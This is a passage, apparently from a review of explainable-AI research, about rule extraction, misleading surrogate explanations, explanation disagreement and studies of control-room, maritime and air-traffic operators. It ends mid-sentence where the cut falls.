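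In one study, online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada were shown 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule. The rules came directly from data, so precision here means how often a rule gives the true outcome. The two rules in a pair covered a similar number of cases, mostly with nearly the same precision, but the workers didn't see these figures. In one example of such rules, the shorter rule, "odour is foul", covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The longer rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

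The workers rated which rule in each pair was more plausible. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people preferred the longer rule:

| Topic of the rules | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |

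The preference for longer rules was statistically significant for cities and mushrooms. There was no significant preference for shorter rules on any topic.

Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which the workers couldn't reliably judge whether a rule was true. Operators know their plant, so they have more knowledge to judge a rule by, but expertise doesn't necessarily make people prefer short rules. In a 1993 study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short.

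### Why an extra condition persuades

Two rules from the film data show what can go wrong:

- If a film is in English, its rating is bad. This covers 995 films, of which 518 (52%) have a bad rating.
- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, its rating is bad. This covers 55 films, of which 29 (53%) have a bad rating.

The second rule covers only some of the films that the first covers, and it is correct about as often. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes 20 biases that might affect how people judge such rules. Most of its evidence comes from general psychology experiments, so many of the effects on rule readers are still conjectures.

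People sometimes judge a detailed description to be more probable than a less detailed one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, people read about Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda. Similarly, a film rule with an extra detail may sound more like a real reason.

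The comparison with Linda is limited because an extra condition can increase a rule's precision, though never its coverage. For the pump, adding high vibration to high temperature cuts coverage from 100 readings to 20 but raises precision from 20% to 100%. Preferring the longer rule is a mistake only when the extra condition adds nothing, as with the films.

People may also misread "and". "Films released in 2010 and English-language films" can mean the films that belong to both groups or all the films in either. Someone who reads it the second way will think the longer rule covers more films than the shorter one. When Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions that required the correct reading, the share of workers who failed the entrance quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities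 (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The questions may also have screened out careless workers, so misreading is probably only part of the cause. Misreading should be less common with the pump's rules, because people rarely misread "and" when it joins two complete statements, as in "temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is above 7 mm/s".

Another bias is to ignore how many cases support a rule. With 995 films, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of bad ratings runs from about 49% to 55%. With 55 films, it runs from about 40% to 66%. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed another group both the precision and the number of films for each rule. Higher precision made a rule more plausible (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. An operator might therefore prefer a rule that was right in nine out of ten cases to one that was right in 850 out of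 1,000, although the first result could easily be due to luck.

Readers can also confuse a rule with its reverse. All 20 of the pump's alarms occur at a high temperature, but only 20 of the 100 high-temperature readings set off an alarm. Someone who remembers that every alarm occurs at a high temperature may wrongly expect an alarm whenever the temperature is high. Kliegr and colleagues recommend unambiguous wording for this problem. For several other problems, they recommend counts such as "20 out of 100" instead of percentages.

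One convincing condition may make a whole rule believable. For rules about mushrooms, plausibility rose with the perceived relevance of the rule's most relevant feature (0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of all its features (−0.11). An operator who sees "vibration" in a rule about a bearing may not look closely at the condition next to it.

### How much detail people want

The preference for detail also appears when explanations are longer because they include more of a system's actual reasoning. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied a logic program that draws conclusions such as "this ship is fishing illegally". They shortened its explanations in up to three ways, by removing trivial logical steps, the rules that link facts to conclusions, and background knowledge. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111, who each compared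 six pairs of explanations about events at sea or the weather. Five people with a background in defence did a similar task.

Participants mostly rated the more detailed explanation as more understandable, complete, satisfying and trustworthy. But the most detailed version, which included every logical step, did no better than the version without the trivial steps, and 65% of participants found nothing helpful in the extra text. People also saw no use in being told that 35 °C is higher than 25 °C, and they valued the linking rules most. One of the defence experts needed the definition of "illegal fishing activities", which can apply even if nobody catches a fish.

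Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, not the quality of decisions, and the program had used every fact in the explanations in its reasoning. The study therefore can't show whether people would notice if a detailed explanation gave the wrong reasons.

### Rules that leave out the real reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation hides something its readers would object to. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

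Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some of the students. They also extracted three surrogates from it. They removed every candidate condition that mentioned a feature they wanted to leave out, and they had the search program score surrogates higher for using a feature they wanted to include.

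In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
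| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Most students would deploy the model when the surrogate left out race and gender, but almost nobody accepted it otherwise, although the surrogates' fidelity hardly differed. With only about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people, but the gap between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance. The instructions had warned all the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

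A surrogate can leave out a feature and keep its fidelity if other features carry the same information. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, the model uses one, and the surrogate uses the other. Its fidelity is then 100%, but the reason it gives is false. Lakkaraju and Bastani also derive a limit for less extreme cases:

$$L(E_+,B)\ \le\ L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Here $L$ is the share of cases in which two models disagree, $B$ is the model, $E$ is its best surrogate and $E_+$ is a surrogate without the objectionable features. $\epsilon_R$ is how often $B$ disagrees with the best model that doesn't use those features, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from also banning them from that second model's explanation. If $E$ disagrees with $B$ in 1% of cases, $\epsilon_R$ is 1% and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5%, the misleading surrogate $E_+$ disagrees with $B$ in at most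 3.5% of cases.

A readable rule can also mislead by accident. Suppose the pump model raises more alarms at night because only the night crew logged every trip in the training data. The plant runs at low load at night, so an extraction program might reproduce nearly all of these alarms with the condition "load below 40%". An engineer would find that condition reasonable but would probably object to one based on the time of day. The mistake might go unnoticed until the plant runs at low load during the day and the expected alarms don't come.

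### Stopping an alarm without fixing the pump

Even a rule that gives the model's real reason can lead to the wrong action. Suppose a worn bearing causes both heat and vibration, and the heat itself does no harm. Of the 20 past readings with both values high, 16 came from worn bearings, and the pump tripped after 12 of those. The other four came from sound bearings, and the pump didn't trip after any of them. The pump therefore tripped after 12 of the 20 readings, which is the model's 60%.

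The alarm now goes off at 84 °C and 8 mm/s because of a worn bearing. The operator reads the rule, turns up the cooling water and brings the bearing down to 78 °C. The rule no longer applies, the predicted risk falls to 10% and the alarm stops. But the bearing is as worn as before, so the chance of a trip is still 12 in 16, or 75%.

The rule described the model correctly throughout, so no test of its fidelity would have revealed the problem. In another plant, heat might thin the lubricant and cause the vibration, so cooling the bearing would be the right response. The past readings, the model and the rule could be identical in both plants. If the vibration stays at 8 mm/s after the operator cools the bearing, the fault is probably still there.

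Counterfactual explanations encourage this mistake because they describe a change that would alter the output. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people how a friend named Tom could raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also got an explanation for each of nine features, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

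The third group was significantly more willing than the others to recommend acting on the features, while the prediction alone made no difference. The explanations seem to have changed what people thought would *cause* a higher salary, but didn't significantly change how well they thought the features predicted it. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. The participants were lay people judging an everyday topic, so an engineer may be harder to mislead about a bearing.

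### Two explanations for one decision

An operator who explains the same prediction with a second method may get a different explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were most concerned when the methods gave different top features, ranked those features differently, or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

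The study covered six methods that give each feature a score, including LIME and a program that estimates Shapley values. It did not cover rules. Krishna and colleagues measured how far two explanations agree in several ways, the simplest of which is

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring features in each explanation. For a network that rated criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was better, but it had to be fairly high. The model has seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five, so any two lists share at least three.

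The methods agreed less about a model that sorts news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. For photos, LIME and the Shapley program agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but some methods that score single pixels hardly agreed.

Sarpong and Commey point out that most reported cases of disagreement compare methods that calculate different things. For the pump, high vibration has a Shapley value of 25 points, but fixing it would lower the risk by 45 points, and both figures are correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend counting a difference as disagreement only if it remains after checking that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, fill in missing values in the same way, and have run long enough to give stable results.

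Practitioners rarely run such checks. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the Shapley program 67% of the time it was an option, and the least popular method 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method was inherently better, for example because it was newer or had a better theory, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity.

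Choosing by intuition is risky. In the bail study, it would have favored the surrogate that used jail and court records, and that surrogate hid the model's use of race and gender. *XALIGN* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a source of insight into the model, and notes that existing tools don't support comparing rules with feature scores. If an extracted rule names only temperature while the feature scores rank vibration first, an engineer knows to vary the vibration reading in the next test. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare operators some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

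Different models can also lead to different explanations. Several models may be almost equally accurate on the same data, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Suppose one pump model relies on the bearing's temperature and another on the temperature of its oil. Both may raise the same alarm, and each explanation is correct for its own model.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying one source of chance at a time. They found that networks with about the same accuracy could rely on different features even when they gave the same answer for the same case. For tabular data, the random starting weights generally had the largest effect. Varying these weights often produced fewer top-performing networks than varying other sources of chance, but the networks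 disagreed more in their predictions. A small set of good models therefore doesn't necessarily contain models that work the same way.

When a plant retrains its model, the new model may raise the same alarms for different reasons. The operator needs the reason that applies to the model now in use, but an engineer who wants to learn about the pump shouldn't rely on that reason alone. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns that an explanation of one model is only one of many that the same data allow, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often give the same feature conflicting scores. A feature that matters in nearly all the good models is a better lead for the engineer, though it may still be a symptom rather than a cause.

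### What an imperfect rule can still reveal

An imperfect rule set can still reveal a faulty model. In the bail study, the predictions of the surrogate with race and gender differed from the model's in 1.1% of cases, and the surrogate also included two features the model didn't use. Yet only 10% of the students who saw it would have wrongly deployed the model, almost the same share as among those who saw the model itself.

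Reading a rule can reveal a model's fault if the fault appears as a condition that the reader recognizes as wrong. The extraction program must also be free to use that condition and must not replace it with a more acceptable feature that carries the same information. Letting people ask questions can help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

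A suspicion that the model uses a feature needs a test on the model itself, because a surrogate's rules can include a feature that the model doesn't use. If a rule for the pump includes the night shift, an engineer can take past readings, change only the shift and run the model again. A single changed output proves that the model uses the shift. The same test is worthwhile even if the rules don't include the shift, because the extraction program may have used the load in its place.

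## Do explanations help operators decide?

Most studies with operators measure whether they like an explanation. Some also test whether it helps them understand the model, but very few measure whether it helps them make better decisions. An operator can like an explanation and misread it, or know exactly why a model raised an alarm and still be unable to tell that the alarm is false.

### Feature importance in the control room

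Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested explanations on 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper pulp production. The mining operators run flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed rock. The pulp operators remove lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, and track the kappa value, a measure of how much lignin is left. Both processes respond slowly to adjustments, so operators have to act on where the process is heading.

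A neural network forecast the copper recovery or the kappa value. A dashboard displayed the forecast, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, the importance of each sensor to the model, and the sensor readings. Operators explored the dashboard in a separate room while thinking aloud. A researcher then covered up a new forecast, and the operator had to work it out from the explanations. This tests understanding, because someone who knows why a model makes its forecasts should be able to anticipate them.

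Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six mining operators used the explanations for this. (The group sizes Brorsson and colleagues give here don't match the participant numbers they list, but the share is about a third either way.) The others forecast the process themselves, as usual, from the sensors they check every day. All the mining operators had trouble finding the right information, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard lacked some of the sensors they normally rely on.

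This habit makes the test hard to score. When the model's forecast is right, an operator who predicts the process correctly also matches the model, even without understanding it. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing correct and incorrect forecasts in such tests. When a forecast is wrong, an operator's prediction cannot match both the process and the model.

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed the interviews from the same sessions. They conclude that feature importance helped operators choose which sensors to look at first, but was not enough on its own. Operators who knew little about AI commonly mistook an important feature for a cause. This confused some pulp operators, because past kappa values were important for forecasting kappa, and kappa doesn't cause itself.

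Most participants also thought that the model adjusted the important features on its own to improve the results. A few believed that it could act on the process directly, for example by changing the dose of a chemical. The model could only make forecasts, but the operators may have assumed that it was another of the automatic controls that plants already have. This mistake could be dangerous, because an operator who thinks the model is already correcting a problem may wait instead of acting.

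Some operators misunderstood the display of past accuracy in a different way, reading its bands as the limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this, participants generally didn't use the accuracy figures to judge how much to trust a forecast.

Operators also found it hard to see why a sensor had received its score, even after browsing its readings. Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason is that people tend to judge a situation by combinations of features and the causal links between them, while the dashboard gave each sensor a separate number. A display of feature interactions might come closer to how operators think, but the study did not test one.

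### What operators ask for

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues began their design by interviewing and observing ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When kappa drifts, these operators plot several related readings on one chart and look back up to eight hours for an obvious cause. If they don't find one, they search for a similar situation from weeks, months or a year ago and check what worked then.

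The new display supported this search. The user set a target range for kappa (27 to 32 in the test), and the program found five past situations that resembled the present one but had kappa inside that range. The researchers called these counterfactual explanations. Such explanations usually give the smallest change that would alter the output. These are looser, because a past situation can differ from the present one in many readings at once. The display also listed the importance of each sensor and let the user plot present and past readings together.

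Five operators from one plant tried it in February 2024. Four said that the counterfactuals and the feature importance together helped them understand the model's predictions. Three said that the counterfactuals alone helped them find out which adjustment to make, and one said that both did. Nearly all used the comparison panel extensively. They also wanted to know more about each past situation, including its date, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what outside influences had affected it.

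These results show what the operators liked. Some questions about the display had correct answers, such as when the target value was at its lowest, but they tested whether someone can read a chart. Because the prototype had wrong sensor names, the researchers told participants to treat it as a mock-up. They didn't measure whether the proposed adjustments would have worked. Past situations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show what happened after an earlier adjustment but not what would have happened without it.

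In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) let pulp operators help design the display. They interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and tested the result with three others. In the interviews, operators asked for brief, direct exchanges with the system, as with a colleague but without the need for tact, and wanted to see that it used their feedback. In the workshops, operators doubted that anyone would keep rating the model's forecasts for long, since the ratings help the model but not the person running the process.

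Operators wanted to change the forecast themselves. An operator would enter a planned adjustment, or something the model doesn't know about, such as moist wood chips, and see the resulting kappa forecast. The operators who tested the prototype liked this idea, and one remarked that "today we guess a lot".

This kind of forecast answers the question operators most often have, but it can mislead them in the same way as the pump alarm that stops when someone cools a worn bearing without repairing it. The three testers worked through invented scenarios in a clickable mock-up, so they could not check whether the pulp would behave as the model predicted.

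Power-plant operators had different favourites. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a unit of the coal-fired plant at Boxberg in Germany (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). A neural network trained on normal operation flags unusual situations, and the dashboard explains each one in several ways. In September 2023, five operators rated the dashboard's elements from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful") in interviews of about 15 minutes.

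All five operators gave their highest rating to an explanation that charted how much each signal had contributed to the anomaly. Most also gave top marks to a comparison of a signal's actual course with its expected one. The operators valued a list of related alarms too, because it spared them from searching for the relevant alarms by hand. The researchers had doubted that this list would add anything, because the control system already displays every alarm.

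Signal contributions probably did so well at Boxberg, when similar scores had confused the mining and pulp operators, because the job is different. The Boxberg control room has to decide where to send a field operator, and a sensor's name points to a piece of equipment. A pulp operator has to choose an adjustment, which a ranking of sensors doesn't provide. The test was also easier at Boxberg, since the researchers had presented the dashboard to the operators before asking for ratings.

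All five operators agreed that the system should raise the alert but never intervene, so that they could judge for themselves whether an anomaly was real. Dix and colleagues designed the explanations to help with this judgment, but they didn't ask anyone to tell real anomalies from false ones.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on factory work, similarly argues that data scientists can interpret importance scores but people on the factory floor can rarely act on them. It suggests replacing a statement about which variable drives a worker's fatigue with an instruction to lower the bench, and calls for studies with operators to test such formats. This fits what the pulp operators wanted. However, someone first has to establish that lowering the bench reduces fatigue, and an importance score is not evidence of that.

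### Advice for ships and aircraft

On ships and in air traffic control, the system often proposes an action, and a person accepts or rejects it. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, explain such proposals by contrast, meaning that they compare the proposed manoeuvre with one the officer might have expected. Their planner gives every possible manoeuvre penalties for the risk of collision, for breaking the traffic rules, for leaving the planned course or speed, and so on. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain why it chose $\tau^*$ over an alternative $\tau'$, the program first collects the penalties on which $\tau^*$ does better:

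$$F_{\text{exp}}=\{f\in F:\ f(\tau^*)<f(\tau')\}$$

Here $F$ contains all the penalties. The program then outputs the penalty on which $\tau^*$ has the largest advantage. For example, the output could be that $\tau^*$ passes farther from another ship.

The result is short and true, but it omits every advantage of the alternative. Suppose the proposed turn passes 200 metres farther from a ferry than the alternative but breaks a traffic rule that the alternative follows. The officer will read only about the ferry. That explains why the planner chose the turn, but an officer deciding whether to accept it also needs to know its drawbacks.

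Four experienced officers each watched four videos of encounters and in total accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the plotted course was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships are involved.

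In one of the encounters with two other ships, three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. The planner couldn't communicate with other ships, so no explanation of its penalties would have resolved their objection. The study can't show whether explanations improved the officers' decisions, because every trial included explanations, the officers could pause and rewind the videos, and Jose and colleagues didn't score the decisions.

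Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed more people for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. They analysed 66 completed responses, about half from captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at chart and radar images of ships on close courses and described what they would do. They then saw the situation again with an assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

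Participants found the assistant's output easy to understand, but they seldom changed their minds because of it. Their median agreement that they had changed what they intended to do was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They had little reason to change anything, because the assistant was always right and their own answers had mostly been right as well, so the low rating doesn't mean that they resisted the advice.

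For the same reason, the survey couldn't show whether officers would follow bad advice, though several worried about this. In their comments they mentioned faulty sensors, false GPS signals and junior officers who would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) directly compared proposals shown with and without an explanation. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors at the French civil aviation school, and 10 students near the end of their training. In a simulator, a program proposed route changes to keep aircraft apart. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed routes. In the other, they also saw a heatmap with green areas where an aircraft could safely change course and red areas where it would come within seven nautical miles of another. After a warm-up, each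 participant did one measured scenario in each condition, and the order of the conditions varied.

With the heatmap, participants were more willing to use the system (p = 0.048), and recordings of their brain activity suggested a lower workload (p = 0.034). But neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the four outcomes tested, and the effect on workload was small compared with the differences between people. The heatmap did not significantly change how much participants thought the system would improve their work.

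In the interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, while the experts came to favour the version without it. Experts feared that it would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and the controllers thought it better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. The interviews don't necessarily conflict with the recordings, since an expert may find a heatmap easy to use in one quiet scenario and still not want it in a busy sector. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they report neither errors nor decision times.

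### Rules against other formats

Experiments that compare rules with other formats have mostly used people who don't work with the system in question. In the largest one covered here, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, 2025) asked 213 people online to adjust a simulated egg cooker with six settings, some of them fixed. Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by testing promising ones, had suggested values that were slightly off. Participants had up to five attempts per egg to correct them.

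Each participant cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or plain text, and each version showed which settings to leave alone and how to tune the others. Participants succeeded with 185 of 639 eggs (29%) without explanations and 344 of 639 (54%) with them. They also needed fewer attempts when they had explanations.

The format did not significantly affect success, the number of attempts, understanding or trust. With 71 people per format, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, whether the information came as rules clearly mattered less than having it.

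The explanations may not account for the whole improvement, because they always came in the second half, after everyone had practised on several eggs. They also contained strong hints. For the ostrich egg, the suggested yolk-to-white ratio was 0.8, the correct one was 0.7, and the range recommended in the explanation was 0.6 to 0.7. Such a hint would be useful to an engineer tuning a machine, but people can follow it without understanding the optimiser any better. The result is therefore weak evidence about explanations that only describe why a model gave its output.

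van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations of that kind in a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. They compared rules, examples and no explanation. A rule stated where the boundary lay between one piece of advice and another. An example described a past situation in which the advice had turned out to be right or wrong.

Rules slightly improved people's understanding by helping them identify the factor that had decided the advice. Neither format enabled people to predict what the system would advise in other situations. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues think this is because both formats covered only a single decision and left out the reasons behind it.

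The pump's rule has the same problem, because it is equally convincing whether the bearing is hot or the temperature sensor has drifted. The operator can tell which only by checking something outside the explanation, such as a second thermometer.

### How to detect over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and the opposite mistake is rejecting an output that is right. A study can detect over-reliance only if some of the outputs are wrong, and it can show that explanations contribute to it only if it includes a comparison condition without them.

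Suppose operators judge 50 predictions about whether a pump will last the shift, of which 40 are right and 10 are wrong. These invented results show what explanations might do:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, out of 40 | 32 | 38 |
| Wrong predictions rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 50 | 38 | 40 |

With explanations, the operators make the correct decision 80% of the time, up from 76%. But they catch only two of the model's ten mistakes, down from six. If each missed mistake means a pump that trips unexpectedly, the plant is worse off. A study that included only correct predictions would have shown acceptance rising from 80% to 95%, and the explanations would have looked like a success. Researchers therefore have to report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

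It also helps to ask people for their own judgment before they see the model's output, as Jirak and colleagues did. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to a right one, and from a right answer to a wrong one. The maritime survey could have measured this if it had included some wrong advice. One drawback of this design is that operators who have already committed to an answer may be less easily swayed than those who see the model's output first.

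Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from missing a model's errors or relying too much on explanation tools. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, and explanations did not help them notice that the predictions were wrong. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that even data scientists rely too much on tools meant to explain models.

### What has not been tested on operators

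None of the control-room, ship and air-traffic studies described here deliberately included wrong outputs, and none measured whether explanations improved decisions. Only Cartocci et al. and Jirak et al. showed participants the same kind of situation with and without an explanation. Apart from the maritime survey, the tests involved at most 52 people, 10 of them students. Researchers from the automation company ABB worked on all the process-industry studies, so it would be useful for others to repeat them.

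The working operators in these studies saw importance scores, past cases, contrasts and heatmaps, but never an extracted rule set or a display of feature interactions. The study by Blom and colleagues came closest, but its five defence experts only compared a logic program's explanations and didn't have to act on them. Claims that extracted rules help operators therefore rest mainly on laboratory experiments with people who aren't working operators.

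A trial with working operators wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong outputs that operators accept from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need the following number of judgments of wrong outputs in each condition:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.4\big)}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 94$$

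Fourteen operators, as many as in the mining and pulp study, could supply these judgments if each judged seven wrong outputs with explanations and seven without. If one output in five is wrong, each operator would need to judge 70 outputs, which would take a little over an hour at one minute each. Operators already spend whole days in training simulators, where a wrong decision does no damage. The formula gives only a rough guide because it treats all judgments as independent, and repeated judgments by the same person are not.

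## How can complex rules be made usable?

Developers can shorten rules by penalizing extra conditions, as NeuroRule does, but a faithful rule set for a complicated model may still be hundreds of lines long. In that case, they can change how the rules are displayed, train a model that people can read directly, have the system comment on the operator's own ideas instead of giving advice, or use a language model to put explanations into plain words. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and most of the tests so far involved laypeople or no users.

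### Lining up the conditions

Most programs print rules as sentences, so a condition on vibration may come first in one rule and last in the next. Here are three invented rules for the pump:

- If temperature is high and oil pressure is low, alarm.
- If vibration is high and temperature is high, alarm.
- If load is low and vibration is normal, no alarm.

The same rules are easier to compare when each feature has its own column:

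| Temperature | Vibration | Oil pressure | Load | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | | Low | | Alarm |
| High | High | | | Alarm |
| | Normal | | Low | No alarm |

If the rules are set out in a table with one row per rule and one column per feature, the reader can find every rule about vibration by looking down one column. Unlike a full decision table, this table doesn't double in size with each new feature.

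Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, tested such layouts online with 338 people and analysed the responses of 303. Each person saw the same 18 rules as ordinary text, as text in columns, as small graphics in columns, or as both graphics and text in columns. The rules had up to three conditions each and used eight features, which could be low, medium or high. The researchers named the features after minerals and invented a disease because people in a pilot study had answered questions about diabetes from general knowledge.

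In one task, participants learned one or two of a person's values and had to say which risk most of the matching rules predicted. In the other, they looked only at the rules for one outcome and found the most common value of a feature. Both tasks took about 40 seconds with ordinary text. The table shows how many seconds the other layouts saved:

| Layout | Finding the most common prediction | Finding the most common value |
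|---|---|---|
| Text in columns | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Graphics in columns | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Graphics and text in columns | 18.6 | 9.9 |

Accuracy was high with every layout and within three percentage points of the accuracy with ordinary text. The columns accounted for most of the time saved. Adding graphics saved about one more second in the first task and four more in the second.

An operator with a complete set of readings doesn't need to search the rules, because a program can find the ones that apply. Columns will probably be more helpful to an engineer or auditor, who has to compare many rules. But the experiment measured only how quickly people found answers, not whether they understood the model better afterwards.

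The table's drawback is its size. The 18 rules have at most 54 conditions, but the table has 144 cells for them. With 200 features, nearly every cell would be empty, and two conditions of the same rule could be a screen apart. Putting the most frequently used features first and letting people sort and filter the rules would both help, but the experiment tested neither.

### Showing only what applies now

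For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about explanations of house prices, diabetes risk, self-driving cars and bird recognition. The participants looked at cards with mock-ups of twelve kinds of explanation, including rules. Several found rules logical and easy to understand, but this advantage disappeared quickly as the rules got longer. A few wanted a trimmed version with details available on request, and one wanted to see only the rules related to their own house.

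Jin and colleagues suggest that if a display does show the full rules, it should highlight the clauses that describe the current case. One participant in their study complained that a short rule for recognizing a bird "could apply to so many other birds". Some participants mistook the rules for instructions that people had given to the AI.

These preferences come from a few people looking at paper cards, and nobody measured whether trimming helped them. Trimming still seems sensible for alarms, and methods such as Anchors already produce short rules for single decisions.

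When a display trims a rule list to the line that applies, it must also show the conditions that follow from failing the earlier lines. If the pump is at 84 °C and 5 mm/s, the second line of its list applies: "Otherwise, if temperature is above 80 °C, the risk is 15%." The display must show that the temperature is above 80 °C *and* the vibration is 7 mm/s or lower. A case that reaches line 30 has failed 29 earlier lines, so the trimmed explanation can be longer than the line it explains. With RuleFit, the display must include every rule that applies, because the prediction is their sum.

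A trimmed display also hides rules that are about to apply. At 84 °C and 6.9 mm/s, it would show a risk of 15%, although the risk jumps to 60% once vibration passes 7 mm/s. Showing the nearest rule with a different output next to the current one would let the operator see what a small change would do without comparing rules, the task that readers in the alien experiments found hardest.

### Training a readable model instead

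The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models instead of opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes such readable models as using few features with simple interactions. Rudin's argument is strong wherever a readable model predicts well enough. A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives a different output from the original model in one case out of twenty, and the operator can't tell which. A readable model that makes the predictions itself needs no surrogate.

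A readable model doesn't have to consist of rules. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed and which adds up separate contributions from the features. For a yes-or-no prediction, a version with pairs has the form

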